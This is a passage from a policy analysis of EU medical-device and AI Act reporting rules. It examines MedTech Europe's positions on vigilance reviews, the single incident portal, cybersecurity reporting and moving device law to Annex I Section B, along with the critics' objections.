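MedTech Europe's requests on reporting since March 2025 concern data breach and network attack notifications, cybersecurity flaws in devices, and notified bodies that re-examine vigilance reports. It does not appear to have asked for a single form covering both device incidents and fundamental-rights incidents. Its campaign to move AI rules for devices into device law would affect Article 73 of the AI Act much more than these requests would, because the article would no longer apply directly to devices.

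### Notified bodies that re-examine vigilance reports

In its March 2025 paper, MedTech Europe asked the Commission and the MDCG to end the duplicate review of vigilance reports by notified bodies. It wanted this done by reinterpreting the device regulations, not amending them. It argued that the regulations had left the notified bodies' role much as it was under the older device directives, and that lawmakers had given notified bodies access to EUDAMED for transparency, not so that they could assess individual cases.

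The paper takes its cost figures from the association's own 2024 survey but does not give the number of companies that answered or the spread of their fees. At the average fee of €285, the upper figure of €600,000 a year would pay for about 2,100 reports. Most of the industry's companies are small or medium-sized, so few are likely to file that many, and the upper figure is a poor guide to what a typical company pays. The paper also does not estimate how often a notified body's review catches something the authority missed, which would be the best test of its claim that the reviews add little to safety.

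The European Commission has partly taken up the complaint. In December 2025 it published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which would revise both device regulations. In one recital, the Commission calls for clearer roles for authorities and notified bodies in assessing vigilance cases, and for removing unnecessary overlap.

### A single entry point for digital incidents

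In March 2026, MedTech Europe welcomed the Commission's proposal for a single entry point, part of the Digital Omnibus package of changes to EU digital law. A company would file a notification once through this portal, which would pass it to each authority that needs it ("report once, share many"). The association complained that manufacturers currently have to deal with different authorities, formats, deadlines and languages.

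The portal in the Commission's proposal of November 2025 would accept notifications under five laws, but not AI Act incident reports or device vigilance reports. The two laws that matter to most device makers are the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the NIS2 Directive (on the cybersecurity of important services and industries). The others deal with the financial sector, electronic identification and operators of critical infrastructure. MedTech Europe discussed only the GDPR and NIS2, and did not ask lawmakers to add Article 73 or vigilance reports.

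A hypothetical cyberattack shows how much the portal would leave out. Attackers break into a hospital's installation of the nodule finder, copy thousands of scans and alter some of the results. A radiologist notices the changes just in time to prevent serious harm to a patient.

| Report | Who files it | Deadline | Through the portal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance report under device law | Manufacturer | 15 days | No |
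| Data breach notification under the GDPR | Hospital | 72 hours (96 under the Digital Omnibus proposal) | Yes |
| First notification under NIS2, if the incident is significant | Hospital | 24 hours | Yes |
| Fundamental-rights incident under Article 73, if someone broke data protection law | Manufacturer | 15 days | No |

In this case the portal would help the hospital but not the manufacturer. It would help a manufacturer if attackers hit the manufacturer's own network or the patient data it controls.

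MedTech Europe also questioned how notifications made through the portal would reach the right authorities, and whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could coordinate work on both data breaches and cyberattacks. It objected to NIS2's 24-hour deadline, which it said forces organisations to file incomplete reports while they are still dealing with an attack.

### Cybersecurity incidents in devices

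Device law requires manufacturers to report a cyberattack only if it qualifies as a serious incident. Medical devices are also exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers of other connected products to report attacks on them. The European Commission called this an important gap.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal would fill the gap by adding Article 87a to the MDR and a matching article to the IVDR. Manufacturers would have 30 days to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The reports would go through EUDAMED to ENISA and to national cybersecurity response teams. When a vigilance report already covers such an event, the same bodies would receive that report automatically. Device law would have its own version of "report once, share many", separate from the portal the Commission had proposed a month earlier.

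MedTech Europe's May position paper, *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026), calls for a clear distinction between cybersecurity incidents that affect patient safety, which should go through the established vigilance channels, and those that harm no patient, which should not trigger vigilance duties. One of its examples of the latter is a diagnostic instrument that loses its connection to the hospital network but keeps working correctly offline.

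The paper's amendments would move the Commission's article into a separate cybersecurity section without altering its text, so manufacturers would still send the same reports to the same bodies by the same deadline. The association wants the separate section for legal clarity, because words such as "incident" and "severity" have different meanings in device law and cybersecurity law. It also argues that manufacturers need time to develop patches before they disclose a vulnerability, but its amendments leave the 30-day limit unchanged.

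### New deadlines and the state of EUDAMED

The December 2025 proposal would also extend the deadline for vigilance reports from 15 to 30 days for serious incidents that do not involve death, serious deterioration in health or a public health threat. Device law defines a serious incident by those three outcomes or the risk of them, so the longer deadline would presumably apply to near misses.

In the stroke example, the manufacturer received its audit results on 3 December. If the audit did not link the software to any further deaths or injuries, the change might move the device report's deadline from 18 December to 2 January. A fundamental-rights report on the same results would still be due on 18 December, so the two deadlines would no longer match unless lawmakers also removed the AI Act report.

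Other changes would reduce routine paperwork. Manufacturers would update their periodic safety update reports less often, and notified bodies would review them as part of their ordinary surveillance. Findings from clinical follow-up could go into the clinical evaluation report instead of a separate document. The European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate vigilance.

The Commission has introduced the EUDAMED database in stages. Four modules, covering companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance, became mandatory on 28 May 2026. The vigilance module was not among them and does not appear to be in mandatory use as of early December 2026, so manufacturers still report to national authorities through national channels. The delay also affects the new cybersecurity reports, which would use the same electronic system.

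### What the move to Section B would change

The December 2025 proposal would move the MDR and the IVDR to Section B. The main AI Act provisions that still applied directly to high-risk AI devices would then be the classification rule in Article 6(1) and a group of articles that amend the sectors' own laws.

AI devices that need a notified body would still be classified as high-risk, but they would no longer be directly subject to the AI Act's technical requirements (Articles 8 to 15), provider and deployer duties (Articles 16 to 27), or monitoring and reporting rules (Articles 72 and 73).

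The Commission could restore some of these rules through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted in a law. It would gain the power to add to the general safety and performance requirements that every device must meet under device law, but it would not have to use that power. If it did so for high-risk AI devices, it would have to "take into account" Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act (Articles 8 to 15).

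The Commission could reintroduce much of Article 72 this way. If it copied the AI Act's technical requirements into device law, manufacturers would have to keep their devices compliant with them, as with any other safety requirement. The Commission can also amend the list of what a surveillance plan must cover, so it could require manufacturers to compare accuracy across patient groups.

The reporting duty in Article 73 would be harder to restore. Device law defines serious incidents by their effect on health, and a new product requirement would not change that definition. In the example of software that underestimates Black patients' pain, the manufacturer would not have to file an incident report under either law. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the vigilance rules themselves to restore the duty.

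Adding to the safety and performance requirements would not replace the deployer duties in Article 26 either, because those requirements apply to the product and its manufacturer. They would not oblige a hospital to monitor an AI system or notify anyone of an incident.

The December 2025 proposal for devices refers only to the technical requirements, whereas the machinery rules must reflect Articles 72 and 73. Parliament and the Council could add the other articles during negotiations.

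A separate part of the proposal would reduce the number of AI devices that count as high-risk. It would rewrite the classification rule for medical software so that more low-risk programs fall into Class I, a change that MedTech Europe strongly supports. AI in most of these programs would not be high-risk, whichever section of Annex I lists the MDR.

### MedTech Europe's case for the move

MedTech Europe mainly argues that one set of product rules and one assessment would be enough. Its paper *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. The MDR already requires the company to prove clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. The association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this work without adding a meaningful safety check.

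The example overstates the duplication. For Section A products, the AI Act makes its technical requirements part of the assessment that the product's own law already requires, so the company would not need a wholly separate procedure. It would still have to satisfy two sets of requirements, and its notified body would need to be qualified to assess both. MedTech Europe's March 2026 paper makes the more persuasive point that few notified bodies may have the necessary AI expertise. But the move would only partly solve that problem, because notified bodies for AI devices would still have to meet the AI Act's specific requirements for them.

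The May 2026 paper also argues that the move would let manufacturers report problems with AI devices to the same authorities that oversee all other devices, and that these authorities could then respond faster when several products interact. This is the clearest link MedTech Europe draws between the move and incident reporting. The benefit may be small, because the device regulator is already the default authority for AI in devices under the AI Act, and reports of deaths and injuries already go through vigilance.

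The paper also points to aviation, a Section B sector in which the EU's aviation safety agency builds AI requirements into its existing safety rules. The comparison is limited because aviation has a central EU agency for safety certification, whereas 51 notified bodies certify devices under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR.

MedTech Europe wants to keep the AI requirements. Its amendments would require the Commission, within 12 months of the revision's entry into force, to adopt a delegated act adding the relevant ones to device law. This "time-bound" process would correct the main weakness in the Commission's text, which lets the Commission decide whether to act. If the revision entered into force on 1 July 2027, for example, the act would be due by 1 July 2028, a month before the AI Act's high-risk rules are due to apply to devices.

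Like the Commission's proposal, the amendments refer to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, so they would not restore Article 26 or Article 73. The paper describes the result as "maintaining the same level of safeguards". This is true of the technical requirements only if the Commission copies them in full, and it is not true of fundamental-rights reporting.

MedTech Europe and five other organisations repeated the case against parallel rules in their joint statement of October 2026.

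### The objections

Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticised the move in March, when Parliament was considering it as part of the AI omnibus. The organisation warned that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. It rejected the idea that "mirroring" the AI Act's requirements in device law would make up for this loss.

MedTech Europe replies to such criticism that the move does not reduce "oversight, control or safety verifications" but applies them within device law. Whether that is right depends largely on rules the Commission has not yet written. The reply would be strong on product design if those rules had a binding deadline and copied the technical requirements in full. Health Action International's warning is reasonable under the December 2025 text, because AI devices could remain without specific AI requirements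 for as long as the Commission chose not to act.

In its July comments on the move, the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) objects to the loss of the deployer duties, including the duty to notify incidents. MedTech Europe's May paper does not address this point, since its amendments deal only with requirements for products.

The move would remove more duties in some countries than in others. Germany already requires professional users of devices to report suspected serious incidents to the national device regulator, so hospitals there would still have to report a missed stroke that killed a patient. They would no longer have to tell the manufacturer and the authorities about a fundamental-rights incident, or monitor how the AI performs. In a country where hospital reporting is voluntary, the move would also remove the duty to report deaths and injuries, if Article 26(5)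 covers them.

TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection organisations, also opposes the move. In its September press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned against a "sector exit" for medical devices under cover of the device-law reform. In the headline, it asked whether politicians could call for AI tests while deleting AI rules. Companies in the TÜV group act as notified bodies, so the association has a commercial interest in how the EU assesses AI, just as MedTech Europe's members have an interest in cheaper compliance. The association's interest is complicated, because notified bodies would still certify AI devices in Section B.

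### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council have already negotiated once over whether devices should stay in Section A. The Commission's original AI omnibus proposal of November 2025 left them there. On 26 March 2026, Parliament voted to move the product laws in Section A, including the MDR and the IVDR, to Section B (IPN, *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, 2026). The Council wanted both sets of rules to keep applying to devices.

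The deal of 7 May 2026 followed the Council's position, moving machinery to Section B but not medical devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. The association and two other industry groups had written to the Commission's president and to member states' representatives asking for the same treatment for medical devices. After the deal, MedTech Europe called the revision of the device regulations "the critical vehicle" for its request. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) also expected that revision to become the main forum for the dispute.

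Parliament's public health committee has approved its changes to the December 2025 proposal. They largely keep the original text, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, so the committee probably kept the move to Section B. Parliament as a whole had supported the move in March.

EU health ministers discussed the revision in September, but the Council does not appear to have published an agreed position by early December 2026. Its stance in the omnibus negotiations suggests that some governments will resist moving medical devices to Section B, although its agreement on machinery shows that it does not object to Section B in principle.

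If lawmakers adopt the move before 2 August 2028, Articles 72 and 73 may never apply directly to medical devices. If they adopt it later, manufacturers will have to comply with both articles for a time and then switch to whatever replaces them. Adding AI checks to an existing surveillance plan carries little risk in either case, because device law may well require similar checks later. Setting up a separate procedure for fundamental-rights incidents is riskier, because neither the Commission's proposal nor MedTech Europe's amendments would keep the duty to report them.
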